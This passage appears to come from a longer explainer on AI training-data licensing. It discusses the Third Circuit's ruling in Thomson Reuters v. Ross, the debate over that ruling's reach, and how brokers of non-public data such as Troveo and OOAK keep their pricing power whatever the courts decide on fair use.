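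The Third Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence for using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to train a competing legal search tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the judges held that copyright protects the headnotes and upheld the decision against Ross. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while many of the best-known AI suits are in California and New York.

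Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks it should worry companies sued over generative AI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance, which favours broader fair use, thinks the court was wrong. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Ross also competed directly with Westlaw, whereas a pedestrian detector trained on someone's holiday videos doesn't compete with the videos.

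Mills reads the ruling as broadly as possible, to mean that training is not fair use if a market for licences exists or is emerging. Under that rule, every new deal would make scraping harder to defend, so owners would have a reason to sign deals even at low prices. Other courts seem unlikely to go that far, since almost any owner could then defeat a fair-use defence by pointing to a licence someone else had sold.

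Neither outcome would have much effect on data that developers can't copy. Fair use may excuse copying, but it doesn't require an owner to hand over files that were never public. Troveo markets its footage as non-public and tells owners that unused recordings are often worth more than polished videos already online. The Paris start-up OOAK sells AI laboratories real company records for training agents. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in late 2026, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026). Developers can't scrape such records from the web, so OOAK's customers would still have to pay even if developers won every fair-use case.

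Some developers also want licensed material for technical reasons. Davis told Luminate that buyers increasingly ask for recordings free of AI-generated content, because repeatedly training on model output can make new models worse. A broker that gets footage directly from the person who filmed it can offer better evidence of its origin than a scraped copy provides.

The effect of fair-use rulings on owners of driving footage would depend on whether the footage is already public. Broad rulings would weaken the position of a dashcam owner who has posted a thousand near-collisions on YouTube, because developers could copy the videos without paying. A delivery firm whose recordings have never left its own servers would keep its bargaining power whatever the courts decide, though it would still have to find a developer who wants them.
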